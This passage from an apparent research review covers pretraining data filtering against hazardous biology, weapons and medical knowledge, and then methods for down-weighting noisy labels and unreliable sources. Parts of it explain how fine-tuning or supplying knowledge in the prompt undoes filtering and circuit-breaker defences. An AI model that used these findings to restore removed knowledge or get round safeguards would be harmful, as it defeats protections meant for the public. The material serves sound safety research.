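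The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the parameters, so a small change can bring it back. A filtered model never learned most of this material and has to learn it from the new text.

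Even so, the attack used little text. If the removed documents were of average length, the blocklist cut about 42 billion tokens from the main stage of pretraining, and the attack used less than 1 per cent of that amount. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect suitable training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing a similar recovery takes in models trained on protein sequences.

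The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and mixed the results into the annealing text. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with biological language, but didn't give them a consistent set of false beliefs.

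### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well the filtered models could use knowledge from the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of a subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when the team fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed.

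How much this matters depends on how easily people can find the document. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine returns it, a person can read it without the model's help. The model might still help by explaining the document or combining it with others, which a test of single abstracts does not measure. A company that runs its own model could use the same weakness to give approved scientists access to a database of sensitive papers while withholding it from everyone else.

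### Anthropic's experiment with weapons data

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared several ways to recognise text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely a document used names from a list of dangerous items. Another used a "canary" model that specialised in harmful text, and flagged a document if the canary predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The method that needed the most computation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the document broke a written set of rules.

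The team tested most of these classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96, where F1 combines recall and precision and a perfect filter scores 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The team used the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much.

They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the small model had flagged, which should have made the filter more precise. But the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. A second check puts some harmful documents back, which could explain why filtering lowered scores less, but not why scores rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that the artificial test documents differed too much from real web pages. A high F1 score on such a test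 does not guarantee that a filter will work in pretraining.

For the main result, the team trained one model on unfiltered data and another on the same number of documents after filtering. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. This is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of the original score. Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33 per cent reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25 per cent that random guessing would produce:

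remaining share = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filter thus removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors, because even the unfiltered model scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Each accuracy figure has a stated margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 per cent.

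Suppose the model can answer some questions correctly and guesses at random among the four choices on the rest. A score of 33.7 per cent then means it can answer 11.6 per cent of the questions without guessing, and a score of 30.8 per cent means it can answer 7.7 per cent. Even the unfiltered model could answer few of the questions without guessing, so the experiment cannot show how filtering would affect a model that could answer most of them.

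Chen and colleagues could adjust the threshold, and the 33 per cent figure comes from a setting that caused no significant drop on any harmless test, including those for prose, code, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology. That setting may partly explain why the effect was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the blocklist removed one document in twelve. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

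### Filtering single tokens

A long, otherwise harmless document may contain two dangerous sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the entire document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain, the subject they wanted the models not to know. They aimed to preserve the models' knowledge of everything else, including biology.

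Labelling tokens is difficult because a word's meaning depends on its context. "Virus", for example, can be a term from medicine or from computer security. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature responds to something different, such as references to health or to a particular drug. Language models described each feature and sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After a quality check, 600 medical features remained.

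A token counted as medical if it activated two or more of these features at least four standard deviations above the average. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated any of the features at all, and the software repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This let it label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

This procedure needs a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes too much compute to run on a full corpus. Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample, then trained a classifier on those labels that needs much less compute. The classifier reads the text in both directions, so it can use the words after a token as well as those before it. Its F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model used in *Deep Ignorance*.

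The researchers then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. Masking leaves a medical token in the text but ignores its loss, which amounts to giving the token a weight of 0 in the update rule. The model is not trained to predict the word "catheter", but it can still use the word as context for predicting the next non-medical word, and may learn something about it that way. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model cannot use it even as context. This prevents more learning but leaves gaps in the sentences.

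At every setting tested, from 3 to 50 per cent of tokens filtered, token filtering reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to open questions about health to be 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

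### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. With token removal, the model with 1.8 billion parameters was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size.

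Large slowdowns can correspond to moderate differences in loss. Suppose ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 10 per cent. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, the filtered model's loss is then about 50 per cent higher. The 7,000 figure also appears to depend on extrapolation. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so if the amount of training text grew in proportion, the largest used only about 900 times as much computing power as the smallest.

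The slowdown also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing power to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning the models on medical text, comparing filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random internal activity on a chosen subject. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. As models grew, the training needed to restore the knowledge fell as a share of the original training under all of these methods, but it fell more slowly with filtering than with RMU.

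### Wrong labels and refusals

The classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19 per cent. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less effect once the rate was high.

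A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting the threshold low, so that the filter removes almost all medical text and much other text too. Larger models can learn the other subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, but it also lowered performance on everything else. Their token classifiers were only slightly worse when trained on rough labels, for which a language model labelled whole documents and every token took its document's label.

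Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on toxicity-filtered text were worse at detecting toxicity, which suggests that filtering out a subject could also make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, the effect depended on the filtering method. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

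Rathi and Radford attribute this to the model only having to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because it mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text. In support, they found that the filtered models had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but probably not to refuse questions about infections while answering those about neurology.

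### Whether filtering is worth the cost

Filtering is most useful for open-weight models. A company that keeps its parameters private can check prompts and answers, block users and correct mistakes after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can switch off any external check, and that the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

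Losing useful knowledge is a bigger drawback of filtering than the computation it requires. If a filter removes only explicit text about weapons, the model still learns the surrounding science, and a capable model may be able to work out some of the missing information. A filter broad enough to prevent this could remove much of microbiology and chemistry, which researchers and doctors need. The medical experiment shows that a developer can remove a large subject while mostly preserving related ones, but few people would want a general assistant that knows no medicine.

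A model with a search tool can also look up much of what the filter removed, so the developer needs other safeguards, such as checks on what the model is asked to do. These safeguards might make the filter unnecessary for a model that only the developer can run. Rathi and Radford reply that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give such checks more to detect.

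Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter. A programmer who repairs a flaw in a web server needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and both may learn this from the same page. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved case because the harmful and useful abilities are closely connected. Token filtering does not solve this problem, since even a single sentence can be useful to both people. Rathi and Radford themselves call filtering a "blunt instrument" and say it is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. They suggest a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dual-use text and marking the hazardous sentences. Other researchers try to confine the knowledge to a removable part of the network.

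The results so far also depend on what developers try to remove. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Specific scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A model can pick up a tendency from almost any text and show it without needing precise facts. This hypothesis would explain why Maini and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. But filtering out knowledge has failed too. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and other work in which filtering out narrower scientific topics did not provide a lasting safeguard.

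Another objection is political, since a filter that can remove weapons research can also remove information about a massacre or an opposition party. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censorship, notes that keyword and website filters work well for removing particular facts and historical events. Someone who filters a public dataset could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Ordinary quality filters carry the same risk, but a topic filter makes it easier to target one subject.

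The evidence supports filtering as one of several safeguards for open-weight models, mainly for scientific subjects with fairly clear boundaries. The evidence is much weaker for the most capable models. The language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, apart from Anthropic's, whose size Chen and colleagues give only as "medium". None of the experiments tested whether filtering makes a person less able to carry out a dangerous task with a model's help.

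### What developers report doing

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Outsiders can seldom judge how much it achieves. O'Brien and colleagues found public statements about filtering harmful content from several leading developers, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. They say the missing details make it hard to work out why filtering succeeded in one model and failed in another.

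Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information from the training text. It did not filter separately for individual harms, but plans to do so for future models. It relied mainly on safety training after pretraining to prevent Beam from giving harmful answers, and rated the model's biological, chemical and cyber risks as limited compared with similar open-weight models.

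## Giving doubtful examples less weight

Filters for quality and for dangerous subjects do little to remove well-written examples that are wrong. A developer who suspects some examples are wrong, but doesn't know which, can train on all of them and give the doubtful ones less weight. Researchers have mostly developed methods for doing this with image classifiers, where each picture comes with a label such as "bird". They call wrong labels "label noise".

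Most of the methods use the loss to decide which labels to doubt. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) gives the usual explanation that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Early in training, an example with a low loss is therefore more likely to have a correct label.

### Two photographs with the same loss

Suppose a training set has 9,900 photographs of airplanes and 100 of birds, and the person who labelled them got 2 per cent of each wrong. Then 98 birds and 198 airplanes are labelled "bird".

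Partway through training, the network might give the label "bird" a probability of 0.02 for one photograph from each group, because it has trained on so many airplanes. Both photographs would then have a loss of −ln 0.02, or 3.91, so no formula that uses only the loss could separate them. A rule that drops every example with a loss above 2 would drop both, and a rule that shrinks the weight as the loss rises would give both the same small weight.

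Dropping every photograph labelled "bird" would be the right choice for about two in three of them. But it would also remove 98 of the 100 photographs of birds, and the remaining two are mislabelled "airplane".

### Dropping examples with a high loss

Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, sets each weight by a cut-off:

weight = 1 if the loss is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise

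The training software calculates the losses, updates the network on the examples whose losses are below the threshold, and repeats. It raises the threshold as training goes on, so harder examples join later. If the two photographs still have the same loss, they join at the same time.

A network that chooses its own training examples can keep repeating its early mistakes. Co-teaching tries to prevent this by training two networks together. Each network ranks a batch of examples by loss and passes those with the lowest loss to the other, which trains on them. With batches of 100 pictures and an assumed noise rate of 40 per cent, each network passes on 60. The two networks start from different random parameters, so they will probably make somewhat different mistakes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* that such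 methods typically need to know the noise rate in advance, which limits their use in practice.

Both methods assume that wrong labels are harder to predict than correct ones. This is plausible if the errors are random, but it may fail if people keep making the same error, such as labelling waffles as pancakes, because the network can learn that error as another simple pattern. *Step-E* (2025) presents a newer method for removing suspect examples during training and includes an analysis in which the method recovers exactly the correct examples. The analysis assumes that correct and wrong examples have clearly separate losses, but the losses of the two photographs are not clearly separate.

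### Using the network's own confidence

Self-adaptive training is the method that Chiu and colleagues tested on airplanes and automobiles. It keeps a stored label for each picture, in the form of a probability for every class. After some ordinary training, the software starts to update the stored labels:

new stored label = α × old stored label + (1 − α) × network's prediction

weight = highest probability in the stored label

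Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the label changes. Suppose α is 0.9 and the network keeps predicting 0.98 for "airplane" and 0.02 for "bird" when shown the real bird. The stored value for "bird" starts at 1, drops to 0.902 after one update, and reaches 0.49 after seven, when "airplane" overtakes it. Meanwhile the weight falls from 1 to 0.51 and then climbs towards 0.98. The real bird ends up with the wrong label and nearly full weight, while the same process corrects the label on the mislabelled airplane.

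The method does handle pure noise well. When Chiu and colleagues gave random labels to all of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the stored labels settled at almost exactly 10 per cent for each class. They also show that, in theory, the best weight under uniform noise is proportional to the probability that the example is correct, so an example with a 50 per cent chance of being correct should get half the weight of one that is certainly correct. But a network's highest probability is often a poor estimate of this chance. According to Chiu and colleagues, the method's inventors attributed almost all of its benefit to the corrected labels and very little to the weights.

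Pseudo-labelling trains a network on its own predictions, so it needs no original labels. The network predicts a class for an unlabelled picture. If the highest probability is above a threshold such as 0.95, the software treats the prediction as the correct answer and trains the network on it. Otherwise it skips the picture. DivideMix, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues tested, combines pseudo-labelling with loss-based selection by replacing the labels of suspicious examples with predictions.

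The threshold only checks confidence, and a network can be confidently wrong. Suppose that early in training it assigns a picture of a bird a 0.96 probability of being an airplane. The picture passes the 0.95 threshold, training raises the probability further, and the picture passes again next time. A correct label would have lowered the probability sharply, but the procedure never supplies one. Because the network uses many of the same parameters for other birds, training may also raise their airplane probabilities from 0.93 to above 0.95, and then they reinforce the error too. Researchers call this confirmation bias. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through, but it doesn't correct those that have already passed.

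### Learning the weights from trusted examples

Meta-reweighting uses a small set of examples whose labels somebody has checked. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, describe each round as three updates. The software makes a trial update of the model with the current weights. It then works out how the loss on the trusted set would change if each training example had a slightly different weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Finally, it goes back and makes the real update with the new weights. For a small step, the change in the weights comes to:

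new weight = old weight + rate × (example's gradient · average trusted gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. If the model has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (2, 1), an example with a gradient of (1, 1) scores 3 and gains weight, while one with a gradient of (−1, −1) scores −3 and loses weight.

This method can separate the two photographs if the trusted set contains birds, because the real bird's gradient should resemble those of the trusted birds. However, if somebody checks 50 randomly chosen pictures, there is a 60 per cent chance that none shows a bird. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of trusted examples strongly affects the results. They propose grouping training examples with similar gradients and checking the one nearest the centre of each group.

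Meta-Weight-Net, a well-known version of the method, calculates each example's weight from its loss instead of storing a separate weight for each example. Ghosh and Lan (2021) explain in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* that a small second network does this calculation, and that the trusted set is used only to train that network. Meta-Weight-Net would therefore give the two photographs the same weight, even if the trusted set contained plenty of birds.

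### Losses that limit the pull of one example

Developers can also change the loss function. With the usual loss, the push on the given label's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. With mean absolute error, the loss is 2 × (1 − p) and the push is 2p × (1 − p), the same as the usual loss with an example weight of 2p. For the two photographs, where p is 0.02, the push drops from 0.98 to about 0.04.

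Ghosh and Lan explain why this loss tolerates uniform noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely. If you add up a picture's mean absolute errors for all the labels it could have, the total is the same whatever the network predicts. With ten classes it is 18. If chance replaces 40 per cent of the labels with random ones, the average loss is:

0.6 × loss with the correct label + 0.04 × 18

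The second part does not depend on the parameters, so the noise does not change which parameters are best. If labellers mostly confuse waffles with pancakes, the second part is no longer constant and the argument fails.

The drawback of this loss is that it also gives correct examples little weight. At the start of training with 1,000 classes, each label has a probability of about 0.001, so even correct examples get a weight of about 0.002. Ghosh and Lan note that deep networks are often difficult to train with this loss on large datasets. They used it only to train Meta-Weight-Net's small weighting network, and proved that the checked set can then contain wrong labels, as long as the noise in those labels is uniform.

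Kumar and Amid's *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) keeps the usual loss and calculates weights from it. The table compares a simple cut-off with three of the paper's rules, each at one possible setting and scaled so that an example with a loss of 0 has a weight of 1.

| Rule for the weight | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 3.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below a loss of 2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
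| 1 − loss ÷ 2, but never below 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 ÷ (1 + loss) | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| e^−loss (equivalent to mean absolute error, apart from scale) | 0.61 | 0.02 |

### Information beyond the loss

A second label helps a great deal if the two labellers make their errors independently. In the bird example, another person with a 2 per cent error rate would confirm 96 of the 98 birds but only 4 of the 198 airplanes. The share of correct labels among the photographs called "bird" would rise from 33 to 96 per cent, and the second person would need to look at only 296 photographs. The gain is smaller if a photograph is misleading, since both people may make the same mistake.

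Other methods record how the network's predictions change during training. As the network learns from some pictures of birds, the probability it gives to "bird" should rise for similar pictures. For the mislabelled airplane, that probability should stay low until the network memorises the picture. But a real bird that looks unlike all the others may show the same pattern. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem with EL2N, a score for the gap between a network's predictions and the given label. The score can be high both for mislabelled examples and for ambiguous ones with correct labels.

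*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) calculates the weight from the probability of the given label and the highest probability of any class. Suppose two examples both have a loss of 3.91, but the network gives another class a probability of 0.98 in the first and no class more than 0.2 in the second. With the method's three adjustable parameters all set to 1, the first example gets a weight of 1.63 and the second 1.98. The rule can therefore distinguish a contradicted label from a merely confusing picture. It still can't separate the bird from the airplane, because the network predicts "airplane" with a probability of 0.98 for both.

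Some data come in more than one form, such as a photograph of a dish and the text of its recipe. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (Zou and Xia, 2026) describes REFINE, a method that uses these forms to decide which examples to keep. For each class, it checks whether the picture, the text or the two combined best reveal wrong labels, and keeps an example if its label passes at least one of the chosen checks. In a test where half the labels were wrong, REFINE kept 56 per cent of the correctly labelled examples with above-median losses. Of these, 92 per cent had passed only one check, so a method with a single check could have lost many of them.

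### Gains and failures at different noise rates

The table shows how accurate the older methods were on CIFAR-10, in per cent, in Ghosh and Lan's 2021 comparison. They took most of the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper.

| Method | No added noise | 40% uniform noise | 60% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.60 | 68.07 | 55.12 |
| Self-paced learning | 90.81 | 86.41 | 53.10 |
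| Co-teaching | 88.67 | 74.81 | 73.06 |
| Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 checked examples | 95.15 | 90.35 | 86.52 |
| The same with mean absolute error and 1,000 noisy examples | 95.23 | 90.80 | 86.31 |

Self-paced learning raised accuracy by 18 points at 40 per cent noise and lowered it by 2 at 60 per cent. It also lowered accuracy when the labels were clean, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 79.95 to 59.79 per cent. In tests with a different network, Chiu and colleagues report that self-adaptive training reached 92.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40 per cent noise and 89.23 per cent at 60 per cent noise.

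More recent comparisons include more realistic errors. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on medical images, including microscope images of tissue in nine classes. In some runs, the chance of a wrong label depended on the image. They measured accuracy both at the end of training and when the network did best on a separate validation set, which also contained wrong labels. The table shows some results for tissue images with 50 per cent noise.

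| Method | Uniform noise, chosen stopping point | Uniform noise, end | Image-dependent noise, chosen stopping point | Image-dependent noise, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.99 | 52.25 | 76.34 | 56.54 |
| SCE, a robust loss | 94.31 | 58.84 | 90.35 | 56.23 |
| Co-teaching | 87.67 | 82.79 | 89.63 | 86.54 |

With uniform noise, stopping ordinary training at the right time worked better than co-teaching, and the noisy validation set was good enough to find that time. Co-teaching was far better when training continued to the end or when the errors depended on the image. With 90 per cent uniform noise, every method ended with accuracy below 11 per cent, about what guessing gives with nine classes.

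Zou and Xia tested consistent errors by changing 40 per cent of the labels in a food dataset to those of related dishes. Ordinary training reached 73.77 per cent accuracy and REFINE reached 83.29. DIST, which keeps an example if the probability of its label is high enough, reached only 74.15. But DIST worked well on captioned aerial photographs with the same kind and rate of noise, raising accuracy from 77.23 to 97.18 per cent. In that experiment, the parts of the network that process images and text were already trained and did not change.

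The gains almost disappeared with real labelling errors. On a dataset of sound recordings with an expert-checked test set, ordinary training reached 60.37 per cent. Only two of the six selection methods did better, and the best, REFINE, reached 61.03. This difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

### Small weights and zero weights

*Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues for giving suspicious examples a small weight instead of zero, because detectors also flag correct examples near the boundary between classes, which can be especially informative. It also covers errors such as a zoo map labelled "cat" in a dataset whose only classes are cats and jasmine plants. Changing the label doesn't help, because neither class is right, but a low weight still limits the damage.

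As in the river gauge example, a small weight may only delay what a weight of 0 would prevent, and the length of the delay depends on the rule. Suppose the score for "bird" on the mislabelled airplane has its own parameter and the step size is 0.1. At full weight, the probability of "bird" rises from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 50 steps. With a fixed weight of 0.02, the same rise takes about 2,400 steps. With the e^−loss rule, the weight also starts at 0.02, but the rise takes only about 570 steps because the weight grows as the network learns the label.

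This can matter even in pretraining, where a false claim on hundreds of pages gets hundreds of small pushes.

A method that is good at telling correct examples from wrong ones may still achieve little if it gives them similar weights. Ghosh and Lan compared Meta-Weight-Net with their own version of it on CIFAR-100, after changing 40 per cent of each class's labels to one of two other classes. At its best, their version gave a correct example more weight than a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the original, but both reached an accuracy of about 57.4 per cent. They suggest that their version's weights may have been too close together.

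### Choosing tokens by excess loss

Language models have the same problem with individual tokens. A token may have a high loss because the model has not learned something useful yet, or because nobody could predict it. *ssToken* (2025) describes a method called Rho-1, which compares two models:

excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under a reference model

The method's developers noticed that some tokens' losses fall during further training, while others stay high, stay low or rise. To make the reference model, developers train the base model further on high-quality text. They then train the current model only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. They mask the rest, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens.

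Suppose two tokens both have a loss of 3.91. One is part of a random serial number, and the reference model's loss on it is 3.85. The other completes a standard definition, and the reference model's loss on it is 0.70. Their excess losses are 0.06 and 3.21, so the model trains on the token from the definition and not on the one from the serial number. The reference model provides the extra information, much as a trusted set does in meta-reweighting.

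An earlier method, RHO-LOSS, applies the same idea to whole examples. A developer could also score a document by the average excess loss of its tokens. According to *CHERRY* (2026), Rho-1 and RHO-LOSS reduce the number of pretraining tokens by a factor of 5 to 10. Computation falls by less if the model still has to process the ignored tokens.

A correct but unusual claim can look like the serial number. If nothing in the reference data resembles the claim, the reference model's loss on it might be 3.80, and training would ignore it. But a popular myth that also appears in the reference data has a high excess loss until the model learns it, and so do clearly written instructions for something dangerous. Excess loss can therefore keep out false or harmful text only if somebody has chosen the reference data carefully.

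## Weighting data by how reliable its source is

The methods in the last section mostly rely on the model's loss on each example. Developers often also know where an example came from. If an annotator has mislabelled many pictures, or a website has published many false stories, a developer can give less weight to everything from that source, including examples that look fine on their own. But the developer first has to measure how reliable the source is, usually without knowing the right answers.

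### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do this for patient records, which contain errors even when nobody can find out the patient's true response. Researchers now use it to combine labels from several annotators:

1. Guess the right answer for every item, for example by majority vote.
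2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing their answers with the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, this time counting accurate annotators' votes more heavily. Each answer is now a probability, so an answer that is 80 per cent likely counts as 0.8 of a match in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 needs a rule for combining votes. Suppose an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time labels a photograph B, and two annotators who are right 60 per cent of the time label it A. Before the vote, A and B were equally likely. Each vote counts as the logarithm of its odds of being right:

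strength of a vote = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

The vote for B has a strength of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20. Each vote for A has a strength of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, and the two together come to 0.81. B leads by 1.39, so the odds in its favour are e^1.39, or 4 to 1, which makes B 80 per cent likely. Outvoting the stronger annotator would take six of the weaker ones. A vote from someone who guesses at random has a strength of 0.

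Now suppose nobody knows these accuracies. The three annotators label 100 photographs and err independently. On average, all three agree on 34 photographs, the strong annotator disagrees with the other two on 18, and each weak annotator does so on 24. If we use the majority vote as a first guess at each correct label, the strong annotator appears to be right on 82 photographs and each weak one on 76. These figures overstate the weak annotators' accuracy, because their own votes helped to choose the answers.

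The algorithm can still identify the better annotator from the pattern of agreement. The strong annotator agrees with each of the others on 58 photographs, but the weak ones agree with each other on only 52. At the first re-estimate, the algorithm gives the strong annotator a 31 per cent chance of being right when outvoted by the other two. That chance passes 50 per cent at the sixth re-estimate and approaches 80 per cent after several hundred rounds, when the estimated accuracies approach 90, 60 and 60 per cent. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Its final answers are right for about 90 photographs, compared with 79 for majority voting.

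The same votes would fit equally well if the accuracies were 10, 40 and 40 per cent and every answer were reversed. Ruling this out requires information from outside the votes. The version of the method in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts with accuracies between 50 and 100 per cent, which assumes that annotators do better than chance. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a project that used the method to merge labels from two language models, starting from 400 human labels. Such information matters even more with only two labellers, because their rate of agreement doesn't show which one is better.

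The full method also allows for annotators who make one kind of mistake more than another. For each annotator, it estimates a table of how often they give each possible answer, depending on which answer is correct. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this table a confusion matrix. Suppose a cautious radiologist labels 95 per cent of tumours "suspicious", but also 30 per cent of healthy scans. Her "suspicious" label multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3, while her "healthy" label is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a healthy scan by 0.70 ÷ 0.05, or 14.

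### Sources that copy each other or share a mistake

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the method's key assumption, that annotators' errors are independent. Once you know the right answer to a question, knowing one annotator's response should not help you predict another's. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption for paid online workers, who generally don't know each other and often live far apart. The assumption is much less plausible for websites, which constantly copy from one another.

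Suppose the two weak annotators are one person with two accounts. The accounts now agree on all 100 photographs, and the strong annotator disagrees with them on 42. The method estimates that both accounts are 100 per cent accurate and that the strong annotator is 58 per cent accurate. More rounds don't help, because these estimates fit the votes best if the errors are independent. The final answers are right for only 60 photographs, although the strong annotator got 90 right. Removing duplicate documents may prevent some of this in web data, but a duplicate check can miss a reworded copy of a false claim.

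People who have never met can also make the same mistake. Suppose ten birdwatchers label 100 photographs, and seven of them learned from the same outdated guide, which gives the wrong name for 20 of the birds. Everyone is right about the other 80. The method then estimates that the seven are always right and that the other three are right 80 per cent of the time, so it gives the three less influence over later photographs. An expert could reveal the problem by checking a few answers, but only if the sample included some of those 20 birds.

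### Trust scores in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train a shared model without handing over their data. For example, each hospital in a network might train the model on its own patient records and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The server combines these updates and sends back a new model. It can't inspect the records, so it has to judge each hospital by its update.

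A method called FLTrust uses a small trusted dataset for this. The server trains the current model on the trusted data to get an update of its own, then compares the direction of each party's update with it:

trust score = the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or 0 if the cosine is negative

The score is 1 if the updates point the same way, and 0 if they are perpendicular or point in opposing directions. The server also rescales every party's update to the length of its own, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending an enormous update. It then takes a weighted average:

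combined update = sum of (trust score × rescaled update) ÷ sum of trust scores

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). A general hospital sends (0.8, 0.6), a children's hospital sends (0.28, 0.96), and a party with corrupted records sends (−4, 3). The trust scores are 0.8, 0.28 and 0. The corrupted update has no effect, even though it is five times as long as the others.

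The children's hospital has accurate records but gets only 26 per cent of the weight. Its update points in a different direction because children differ from the mostly adult patients in the trusted dataset. A clinic for a rare disease might send a perpendicular update and get no weight at all. In a model with millions of parameters, updates from unrelated data tend to be nearly perpendicular. Honest parties with very unusual data can therefore easily score close to 0, and the model then learns little about their patients.

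Meta-reweighting has the same weakness because it also compares gradients with those from trusted data, but weighting by source applies the penalty to everything a party sends. The server's operators can add children's records to the trusted dataset, but only if they already know those patients are missing. The score also measures only the overall direction, so a party that has planted a few harmful examples among ordinary ones may still score well.

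### Language models that learn which source to use

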